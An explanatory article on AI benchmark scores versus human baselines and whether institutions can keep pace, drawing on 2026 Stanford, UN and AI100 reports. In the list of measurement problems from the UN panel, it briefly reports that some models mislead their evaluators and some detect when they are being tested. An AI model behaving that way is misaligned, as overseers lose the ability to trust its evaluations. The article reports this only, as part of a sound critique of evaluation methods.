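# AI performance above human baselines and the gap in societal preparedness

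## The claim that AI is outrunning society's ability to manage it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat people on many of the tests used to compare the two, including PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. Many experts hold that laws, schools, public agencies and even the tests themselves are not keeping up. Three expert groups published versions of that claim in 2026. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) released its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* in April, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* followed in July. In November, a panel of researchers published the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years.

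The claim is that machines do better than people at some task and that institutions cannot cope with what the machines do. A test score is evidence only for the first part, though the two are easily conflated. Judging whether a school system or a regulator is ready requires examining the school system or regulator itself.

### What the terms mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Suppose the tasks are 100 pictures of clock faces, each with the question "What time is it?" A system's score is the percentage of clocks it reads correctly. Researchers do test AI systems on clock reading, and the task is surprisingly hard for them. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI reported that the top model scored 50.1%. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same pictures under stated conditions, and a system passes the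 baseline when it scores higher.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that their results no longer show which is better. If one model reads 99 of the 100 clocks and a better model reads all 100, the difference could easily be luck. The United Nations panel finds that a growing number of standard tests are becoming saturated. Saturation is a limit of the test, so the scores can't show how much better the next model is.

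A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model, and according to Stanford HAI, American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since. General-purpose models can take on a wide variety of tasks. The United Nations panel distinguishes them from task-specific AI, which developers build for one kind of job in one field, and its warnings are mostly about general-purpose models.

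An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with tools toward a goal. A chatbot asked about flights replies with text, while an agent might open the airline's site, compare fares and book a seat. Benchmarks for agents are therefore less like exams. OSWorld, for example, consists of real computer tasks across several operating systems, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it completes.

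### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The AI Index is a yearly collection of data about AI, now in its ninth edition. HAI runs it as an independent initiative that aims to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public reliable figures. Sha Sajadieh led the team that wrote the 2026 edition. Two computer scientists, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, chair its steering committee. Most of the committee's members are academics, but a few come from companies with a stake in AI, including Anthropic and Google. The evidence is mostly numbers, such as test scores, investment totals, employment figures, counts of laws and opinion poll results. Many of these come from outside suppliers such as LinkedIn, McKinsey and the research group Epoch AI.

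In the introduction, Stanford HAI says that governance frameworks, evaluation methods, education systems and the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects are struggling to keep pace with AI. It finds a gap "between what AI can do and how prepared we are to manage it" in every chapter, but does not say there whether the gap has grown over the past year. Stanford HAI's release-day announcement, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), makes the stronger claim that there is "a widening gap". In *Inside the AI Index*, a summary for HAI's website, Lynch (2026) writes that capabilities are advancing quickly, while the ability to measure and manage them is advancing more slowly.

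In their message at the front of the report, Gil and Perrault come close to endorsing the stronger version of the claim. They describe "a field that is scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt", and if that is right, the gap is widening almost by definition. But in the preceding sentence they caution that the data "does not point in a single direction". Their examples from government support this. During 2025, the first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect, and Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws, while the United States moved toward deregulation.

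The United Nations panel has more formal standing. The General Assembly created it in 2025, through resolution 79/325, as the first global scientific body on AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair it. Its mandate is to document where scientists agree and disagree, in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The July report reviews existing research, and the panel presents it as preliminary, with a first comprehensive report due in 2027. According to its disclaimer, the text reflects a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point, and none of it is the official position of the United Nations.

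One section heading in the United Nations report is the claim itself, that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The six problems listed under that heading are all problems of measurement:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- A model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training.
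- More and more tests are too easy.
- Some models mislead the people who evaluate them.
- Some models can detect that a test is under way, which makes their behavior in the test a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere.
- Methods for testing agents are immature, especially where several agents interact.

Elsewhere, the panel describes rules that contradict each other across jurisdictions, and it judges that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. The panel calls this dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said more bluntly that AI capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability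 to adapt".

AI100 is the oldest of the three efforts. It grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009 under the main American scientific society for AI. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed a century-long program, which Stanford accepted in 2014, according to AI100. The first report appeared in September 2016, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). A standing committee of experts frames the questions and recruits a new study panel every five years to answer them. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for the 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*.

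The evidence for this claim is mainly expert judgment. Peter Stone, who chaired the first study panel, told Brown University (2021) that AI100 reports are unusual because they are written by "AI insiders", people who build AI or study its effects for a living. Insiders have a mixed record on judging AI's speed. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for Wooldridge's talk on the new report, said the talk would look back at why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far AI would go after 2021.

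*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 takeaways. One is that the pace of the past five years has no precedent. Another is that AI governance is fragmented and that states increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. The panel also finds that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy a technology that is reshaping billions of lives. None of the 12 takeaways directly compares the speed of AI with the speed of government. Lynch made that comparison when HAI publicized the report, describing a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's statement that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

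Agreement among the three documents is somewhat weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because they are not independent. The AI Index began as an idea within AI100, and HAI now houses both. Toby Walsh sits on the Index's steering committee and served on the 2026 AI100 panel, and Vipin Kumar sits on the same committee and on the United Nations panel. Epoch AI supplied data for the Index and was also the source of the United Nations panel's chart of benchmark scores. These connections do not make the claim wrong.

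### The argument in six premises

None of the three documents sets the argument out in steps. Put together from what they contain, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems pass human baselines on important tasks.
2. They pass them ever faster.
3. Gains on tests turn into real effects on work, security, education and public life.
4. Institutions change more slowly than AI does.
5. The gap between what AI can do and what society is ready to manage therefore grows.
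6. The gap causes harm, or causes people to miss benefits they could have had.

Support for premises 1 and 2 comes from benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models meet or exceed human baselines in science, mathematics and reasoning that combines text with images, and it says without qualification that capability is accelerating. The United Nations panel more cautiously describes progress as rapid and "in some areas accelerating".

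Premise 3 moves from laboratory results to effects on society, and progress can stall between the two. The United Nations panel breaks the path into stages. A technology has to exist, then people need access to it, and then organizations have to adopt it by building it into their daily work. It then spreads from early adopters to other firms, sectors and countries before it shows up in economic outcomes such as productivity. Adoption alone can stall because of cost, missing skills, poor data or reluctance. The AI100 panel finds no sign of AI yet in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Constantin quotes the panel as saying that "AI is not yet paying its way." Economic effects are only one kind of effect, however, and the same panel describes military AI as already a transformative force in active conflicts.

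The United Nations panel cites the speed of adoption in support of premise 4. Electricity took decades to reach most households and the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months. The panel writes that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace".

Premise 5 is supposed to follow from the earlier premises. Let *C* stand for the AI capabilities in use that somebody has to manage, and *P* for what society is able to manage. The gap is *C* − *P*, and it grows over any period in which *C* rises by more than *P*. There is no common unit for the two, so the notation only helps clarify the logic. Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs, because steady progress in AI would also widen the gap if institutions improved more slowly. Nor is acceleration in AI enough on its own, since *P* might be accelerating too.

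Premise 6 covers both the harm AI could cause and the benefits that could be lost. The United Nations panel warns that the gap between capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", for instance if AI enables novices to carry out serious cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. Benefits can be lost when the services needed to deliver them are missing. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the panel credits the result partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients identified. Without such a network, the software would have identified patients who then went untreated. Premise 6 also does not depend on premise 5, because a gap can cause harm year after year without widening.

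AI can exceed human baselines while the gap in preparedness shrinks. Stanford HAI reported that only half of American middle and high schools had AI policies. Suppose that within two years nearly all of these schools adopt clear policies and train their teachers, while models keep outscoring students on every exam by about the same margin. Premise 1 would hold throughout, but premise 5 would be false for schools, because *P* would have risen while *C* hardly moved.

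The gap can also grow while AI stays below every human baseline. Image generators could be worse than any skilled human forger but so cheap that courts and newsrooms receive more fakes than they can check. The AI100 panel holds that AI-generated media have already ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy, which could be true even if the fakes are no better than a professional's. The gap can even grow when AI doesn't improve. If a regulator loses the few engineers who understand the systems it oversees, preparedness (*P*) falls while benchmark scores stay the same.

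## What a human baseline is and how one is set

A human baseline such as "humans score 80%" depends on who took the test and how many of them there were, which questions they answered, how long they had, what they could look up, how much practice and pay they got, and how the researchers combined their answers. Changing any one of these can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between a weak AI model and a strong one.

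A human baseline can depend heavily on who takes the test. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), summarizing the original study, reports that people who had a PhD in the relevant field or were working toward one answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with an average of more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 50% is therefore well above the baseline set by people outside the field but well below the one set by people in it.

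Some benchmarks use the best individual as the reference. MMMU consists of college-level questions that combine text with charts, diagrams and other images. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models on MMMU with the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the company's o1 model, which scored 78.2%, as competitive with human experts on MMMU. The model scored about ten points below the best expert but could still be competitive with experts who scored lower.

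Time limits and pay also affect human baselines. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, experts scored only 53.7% with a 15-minute limit, and they would probably have done better with more time. Pay affects how much effort people make. Crowdworkers, who are paid a small fee for each short online task, earn more by hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers encourages care.

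### ImageNet: a baseline from one careful person

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed each year to build programs that could sort them into 1,000 categories. The often-quoted human error rate of about 5% comes from the organizers' account of the competition, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and is based almost entirely on one annotator's labels.

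The annotator saw a photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and picked up to five. An answer counted as correct if the official label was among those picks, and the same rule applied to the programs. The organizers found that untrained people did badly, most often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. They therefore relied on two people the paper calls expert annotators, whose practice had mainly taught them the list.

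The first annotator practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong. The second practiced on only 100, then labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that won in 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's. If the organizers had published only the second annotator's result, GoogLeNet would have passed the human baseline in 2014 by a wide margin.

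Nearly half of the second annotator's errors, and about 24% of the first annotator's, came from overlooking the right category on the list. Another 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, of which the list has more than 120. A dog breeder would presumably have confused fewer breeds, and more practice would have led to fewer overlooked categories. The 5.1% error rate therefore partly measures how well one person had memorized the list and could tell dog breeds apart.

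With a sample of 1,500 images, the random choice of images shifts the result by only about one percentage point either way. But the result comes from one person, so it doesn't show how much people differ. The second annotator's result suggests that they differ a lot, though some of the gap between the two is surely due to practice.

Both annotators labeled 204 of the same images, which makes it possible to see how much the rule for combining answers matters.

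| Reference | Images wrong, out of 204 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 24 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two annotators | 17.5 | 8.6% |
| First annotator | 11 | 5.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 10 | 4.9% |
| Correct if either annotator is correct | 5 | 2.4% |

GoogLeNet's one-image lead over the first annotator here is noise, since it did worse than the same person on the full 1,500 images. The rule in the last row is very generous to people, because getting 2.4% in practice would require knowing which annotator to believe each time they disagreed. The organizers call this hypothetical person an "optimistic" human. Still, the human error rate on one set of photographs ranges from 2.4% to 11.8%, depending on which of the existing answers are counted.

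Developers can combine a model's answers in similar ways. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison with people has to account for how the answers were combined and for errors in the answer key. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of the original labels on ImageNet's validation images were incorrect.

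### GPQA Diamond: three figures for the same experts

GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, has become a standard test for frontier models. People cite three figures for expert performance: about 65%, 70% and 81%.

The 65% is the experts' score on GPQA as a whole, not on Diamond. Excluding errors that the experts identified in retrospect raises it to 74%. Stanford HAI uses the highest figure, 81.2%, for Diamond. It attributes the number to "expert human validators", the people who checked the questions when the benchmark was built, and cites the original GPQA paper.

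The middle figure, 69.7%, is harder to trace. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and announced that o1 had beaten them. A news excerpt reposted by the website Human Progress gives the experts' score as just under 70%, citing OpenAI. The exact figure appears on the *GPQA* page of a UK government library of AI tests, which credits it to "the paper". That seems to be a mistake, since Stanford HAI cites the GPQA paper for 81.2%. The 69.7% figure most likely comes from OpenAI, but no primary document confirms this.

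Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from how the benchmark's builders chose the Diamond questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, they kept questions that both expert validators had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Choosing questions that the experts answered correctly raises the expert score.

Suppose there are 100 questions. On 50 of them any expert has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 the chance is 40%, so experts average 65%. Two experts try all 100, and the builders keep the questions that both got right. They keep about 40 of the easier questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 50) and 8 of the harder ones (0.4 × 0.4 × 50). A fresh group of experts would score about 82% on the remaining questions, because most of the hard ones are gone. The original two would score 100%, because the builders threw out every question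 that either of them missed, including those missed through bad luck.

The second filter, by contrast, should lower the expert score somewhat, because it removes easy questions that non-experts could answer.

Under a strict version of the rule, the validators would have scored 100% on Diamond. They scored 81.2%, which suggests that the builders also kept some questions that one validator missed, perhaps where that person later recognized the mistake. Because the validators helped choose the questions they were scored on, 81.2% is probably higher than a new expert would score. OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so one would expect them to score lower.

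For that reason 69.7% looks like the better guide to how a newly recruited expert would do, but the text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could search the web. OpenAI also had an interest in a low baseline, since it was announcing a model that scored above it.

Which model first passed the human baseline depends on which figure is used. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question, above the 69.7% baseline but below the 81.2% one. OpenAI called it the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark. Stanford HAI uses the 81.2% baseline and credits a later OpenAI model, o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024. The two milestones are only months apart because models improved so fast, and by September 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page was 95.45%. On a benchmark with slower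 progress, the same difference between baselines could put the milestones years apart.

### Scores as a percentage of the baseline

To put different benchmarks on one chart, Stanford HAI converts each year's best model score into a percentage of the human baseline:

*R* = 100 × *M* / *H*

Here *M* is the model's score and *H* is the human baseline. A result of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. The table applies the formula to six pairs of scores, all from Stanford HAI's chapter on technical performance except the 69.7%. The last column divides the model's error rate by the human error rate.

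| Benchmark and human reference | Human score | Model score | Percentage of baseline | Model errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, expert validators | 81.2% | 93% | 115% | 0.37 |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's probable figure | 69.7% | 93% | 133% | 0.23 |
| LongBench v2, experts with 15 minutes | 53.7% | 57.7% | 107% | 0.91 |
| MMMU, best expert | 88.6% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 1.04 |
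| OSWorld, computer science students | about 72% | 66.3% | 92% | 1.2 |
| GAIA (questions for AI assistants) | 92% | 74.5% | 81% | 3.2 |

In the first two rows, the same model with the same answers is either 15% or 33% better than experts, depending on the baseline.

The last column often gives a very different impression from the one before it. On GPQA Diamond with the 81.2% baseline, the model's score is 15% higher than the experts', but it makes little more than a third as many errors: 7 per 100 questions, compared with 18.8. On GAIA, the model reaches 81% of the baseline but fails more than three times as often as people do. Someone who has to find and fix the mistakes would care more about the last column.

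The formula also has a maximum that depends on the baseline. A perfect score is 123% of an 81.2% baseline, 109% of GAIA's 92% baseline, and 186% of LongBench v2's. When these benchmarks share a chart, GAIA's line can't rise above 109%, while a system that still gets a third of LongBench v2's questions wrong can pass 120%.

When scores are near the maximum, real gains look small as a percentage of the human baseline. Going from 93% to Vals AI's 95.45% on GPQA Diamond moves a model only from 115% to 118% of the baseline, but it removes about a third of the model's remaining errors. I wouldn't use either measure in place of the other.

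Error ratios are unstable when errors are few. On a 198-question test, a 7% error rate is about 14 wrong answers, so a few faulty questions would change the ratio noticeably.

### The missing baseline for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. The model gets a program's code and a description of a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and has to write a working fix. Stanford HAI writes in its top takeaways for 2026 that performance on this benchmark rose in one year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline. The same report lists 76.8% as the best score on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of February 2026.

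The two numbers are compatible only if the human baseline is near 77%. Stanford HAI doesn't give that baseline in the passages that make the claim or in its discussion of SWE-bench. The chapter's appendix lists the sources of the model scores but has no human figure for any benchmark. The baseline may be in the raw data that Stanford HAI publishes separately.

Working backward from the claim gives only a rough estimate of the human baseline, because the leaderboard chart includes only models tested with the same supporting software, while the comparison with people may use higher scores that companies obtained with their own software. If the best score in that comparison was 80%, the implied baseline would be about 80%.

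Whether the leaderboard's best model, which scored 76.8%, is above or below human performance depends on which humans set the baseline. One could argue for a baseline of 100%, because the tasks come from problems that human developers fixed, and the model would then be well short. But those developers knew their projects and weren't timed. Programmers who had never seen the code and had an hour per task might solve far fewer than 77%, which would put the model far ahead. If the baseline isn't specified, the safest reading is that the model solved about three-quarters of the tasks.

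### Rules for reporting a baseline

Two proposals would make gaps like this easier to spot. The first, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out a standard for the reports developers publish about new models, covering benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it. Among other problems, it addresses developers claiming scores "above human average" without defining whose average they mean.

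A developer who uses a human baseline has to do three things under STREAM:

- describe the people in the sample and how it recruited them
- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the AI's
- describe how it elicited that performance, which would include matters such as time, tools and incentives

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, then offer and explain another point of comparison.

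The ImageNet organizers' account, written a decade earlier, would satisfy much of this. It described the practice, the interface, the pace (about one image a minute) and the number of images, but said little about who the two annotators were. OpenAI's text on its GPQA experts and Stanford HAI's claim about SWE-bench Verified would both fall short on most points. STREAM applies to neither, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend to other fields. Its main limitation is that it governs how a baseline is reported, not how good it is. A developer could comply in full with a weak baseline, such as one set by a single graduate student, as long as it disclosed the details.

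*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the people who build benchmarks. It assesses 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from published research and interviews. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. One criterion is that the benchmark includes a human performance level. Others require the score that random answers would earn and the floor and ceiling of the scale.

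The random score helps show how far a model has progressed toward the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, guessing scores 25% and the expert baseline is 81.2%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, so it had covered (39 − 25) / (81.2 − 25), or about a quarter, of the distance from guessing to the experts. Dividing its score by the baseline gives 48%, which overstates its progress because guessing alone would reach 31%. Reuel and colleagues also found that most of the benchmarks they assessed don't report the statistical significance of their results, which makes it hard to know whether a lead of a point or two over people is more than chance.

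The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried replacing the single baseline with a scale. Its AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, cover nine areas of human ability, including language, problem solving, social interaction and vision. Each area has five levels, described in words, and the top level corresponds to the full range of human ability. The first edition placed the leading systems of the time at level 2 or 3.

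A scale like this can show that AI has improved at, say, social interaction without anyone having to claim that it outperforms people. It also makes it harder to treat one high test score as a measure of a whole ability. But the scale is less precise, because experts have to judge which description fits a system best, and they may disagree. The levels are also only a ranking, so the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, and an average across the nine areas would have no clear meaning.

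## When a score above the baseline shows that AI is better than people

A model can beat a carefully documented baseline without being better than people at the skill the test is named after. The baseline may come from the wrong people, the answer key may contain mistakes, the model may have been trained on the questions, or the test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. Some of these faults overstate AI's ability, and others understate it.

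### Four senses of "superhuman"

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls "super-human performance" a vague term that could mean performing better than the average person, the average expert, any individual human, or all of humanity together.

A result can be superhuman in one sense and not in another. On the ImageNet photographs that both annotators labeled, GoogLeNet beat their average and narrowly beat the better of the two, but it fell well short of their combined knowledge.

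The fourth sense also creates a practical problem. Burden points out that someone has to write the answer key, but no person can reliably check the answers of a system that outperforms everyone.

### The dispute over SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks, released in 2019, on which AI systems soon overtook people. By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on its leaderboard. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at where those human scores came from (NLU stands for natural language understanding). The best of the top five systems beat people on six tasks:

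| Task | Best system | People | How people took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 items, majority of five workers |
| CB (whether a speaker is committed to a claim) | 98.6 | 95.8 | 100 items, majority of five workers |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 89.6 | 81.8 | 166 items, majority of four workers |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 96.4 | 91.7 | crowdworkers at $3.60 an hour |
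| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 items, majority of five workers |
| AX-g (a check for gender bias) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100 items, majority of five workers |

People led on the other four, by margins of 0.6 to 3.7 points.

On six of the ten tasks, people answered only 100 items each, while the systems took the full test. For BoolQ, that is about 3% of the test. A score of 89% on 100 items has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the systems' 3.4-point lead could be luck. The leads on MultiRC and ReCoRD are larger and harder to explain by chance, but Declerck and colleagues suspect that people had little reason to try hard on those tasks. ReCoRD paid $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 for six other tasks, and nobody reported what MultiRC paid.

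Some of the "correct" answers were also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is "true", so a person who reads the passage properly loses a point.

Systems could also gain points without doing the task. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, crowdworkers who had to write contradictions often just added a negative word. Models learned this pattern and did surprisingly well even when researchers hid the first sentence, although the task requires comparing the two.

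Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman or that people were still better.

Later evidence has answered some of their objections but not others. In 2023 they could point to mathematics, where people scored 87% and AI 54.2% on a test of word problems called MathQA. That gap has closed. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. This result also weakens two other complaints, that models exploit quirks in the data and that they can't explain their answers. The Olympiad sets new problems each year and awards points for written proofs, so a model wouldn't get very far by remembering answers or finding lucky cues. The complaint about underpaid amateurs doesn't apply to GPQA, whose builders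 tested people who had PhDs or were working toward them.

But new evidence about new tests doesn't correct an old baseline. Stanford HAI still lists SuperGLUE among the benchmarks on which AI meets or exceeds human performance, and the human baseline for SuperGLUE is no more reliable than it was in 2023. Today's models may well be better than people at these tasks, but a comparison with the old baseline is weak evidence of that.

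### Beating people when people wrote the key

Many benchmarks use the majority vote of several annotators as the answer key. A model that is better than the annotators will sometimes be right where the majority is wrong, and the benchmark will count its answer as a mistake. For many tasks, nobody can look up the true answer, which is called the oracle label.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that it is sometimes possible to prove that a model is more accurate than the average annotator without seeing the oracle labels. The method calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate.

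The ceiling comes from how often people agree. Two annotators who are both right necessarily agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Now assume that annotators' successes are positively correlated, meaning that when one is right, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right too. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

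*H* ≤ √*A*

where *H* is the average annotator's true accuracy and *A* is the mean agreement over all pairs. The pairs include each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement.

The floor is

*M* ≥ *G*

where *M* is the model's true accuracy and *G* is how often it agrees with the majority label. When the majority is right, agreeing with it means being right. When the majority is wrong, agreeing is a mistake. The assumption here is that on those items the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's error, so that the credit it wrongly loses makes up for the credit it wrongly gets.

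Suppose there are five annotators, any two of them agree on 80% of items, and a model agrees with the majority on 93%. Of the 25 ordered pairs, 5 match an annotator with themselves and 20 match two different people, so *A* = (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) / 25 = 0.84. The square root of *A* is 0.917, so the average annotator is right at most 91.7% of the time. The model is right at least 93% of the time, so it passes.

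That calculation treats the agreement rates as exact, but they come from a limited sample of items. Xu and colleagues therefore add a confidence score. For *N* items, the chance that sampling error exceeds an allowance *t* is at most e^(−2*Nt*²), and each of the two bounds needs an allowance. Their simpler rule adds half the margin between the bounds, here 0.0067, to *A*, which raises the human ceiling to 92.0%. The remaining distance to 93%, about 0.0098, is the allowance for the model. The confidence score is 1 minus the sum of the two error chances.

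| Items | Error chance, people | Error chance, model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 | below 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 99.99% |

A confidence below zero means that the method guarantees nothing. With 1,000 items, the confidence stays below zero however the margin is divided, so the half-margin rule isn't the cause. The model might still be better than people, but proving it this way takes far more data than most benchmarks contain.

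Xu and colleagues applied the method to a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 items and five annotators per item. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the reference labels 91.9% of the time, against a human ceiling of 90.4%. They report 99.97% confidence that the model was superhuman, but they computed that figure with a lower ceiling of 87.9%, which leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves. The lower ceiling is a reasonable estimate when there are many annotators, but with five it isn't a guaranteed bound. With the 90.4% ceiling, the half-margin rule gives about 58% confidence.

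### Mistakes that people share

Shared human biases are mostly harmless to the first assumption, because people who make the same mistakes also tend to get the same items right. But these biases can make the second assumption false, because models learn from human text and labels and may well repeat the mistakes most people make.

Take 100 items that produce exactly the numbers in the example:

| Items | Annotators who are right | Agreement between different annotators |
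|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 20 ordinary | 4 of 5 | 60% |
| 20 misleading | 2 of 5 | 40% |

On the misleading items, three annotators give the same wrong answer. Across all 100 items, annotators still agree with each other 80% of the time on average. The model gives the majority answer on all 20 misleading items and on 73 of the other 80, so it again agrees with the majority 93% of the time. Someone using the method would conclude that the model is better than the average annotator, but the annotators average 84% accuracy and the model only 73%.

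If all five annotators had fallen for the misleading items, the people would have lost as many points as the model, and the bias wouldn't have affected which scored higher. The bias can affect the comparison when most people make a mistake but a minority avoid it.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions by asking annotators to name the most common color or shape in computer-generated pictures, for which the true answers were known. Both assumptions held. But counting shapes leaves little room for cultural or verbal misunderstanding, and the model in that experiment learned from computer-generated labels rather than human ones. The result is little evidence that the assumptions hold for tasks such as judging whether a comment is offensive. Xu and colleagues advise getting true labels for a small set of items wherever possible, which seems the minimum for taking a certificate seriously.

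Even a sound certificate shows only that the model beats the average annotator, not that it beats the best one, let alone an expert outside the pool.

### Questions with wrong answers

Test questions can be faulty even when nobody disagrees about the truth. One question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, asks what a parsimonious statistical model is. The answer key says "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of the correct answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analyzed. If all the errors across MMLU caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a system that knew everything would score about 93.5%, and a higher score would be suspicious.

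Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers to find the suspicious ones. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that do badly. If the weak models get it right and the strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. Human reviewers inspected the 50 questions that looked worst by this measure in each of nine benchmarks.

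Stanford HAI presents the results as error rates, "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K", a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These numbers are almost certainly counts out of 50 misread as percentages. The highest precision that Truong and colleagues report is 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The same chart also shows 9% and 23%, which would mean 4.5 and 11.5 faulty questions out of 50. A summary by Stanford AI Lab describes its version of the chart as showing the number of invalid questions.

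Even the corrected 84% does not apply to GSM8K as a whole, because the method had picked out the 50 most suspicious questions. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. That count mostly leaves out grading faults, such as when the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for the same question. With grading faults included, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all of them because of such faults. A better grader would fix these faults without any change to the questions.

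The 42% figure is correct for a different benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about the audit, the corrections raised all the scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

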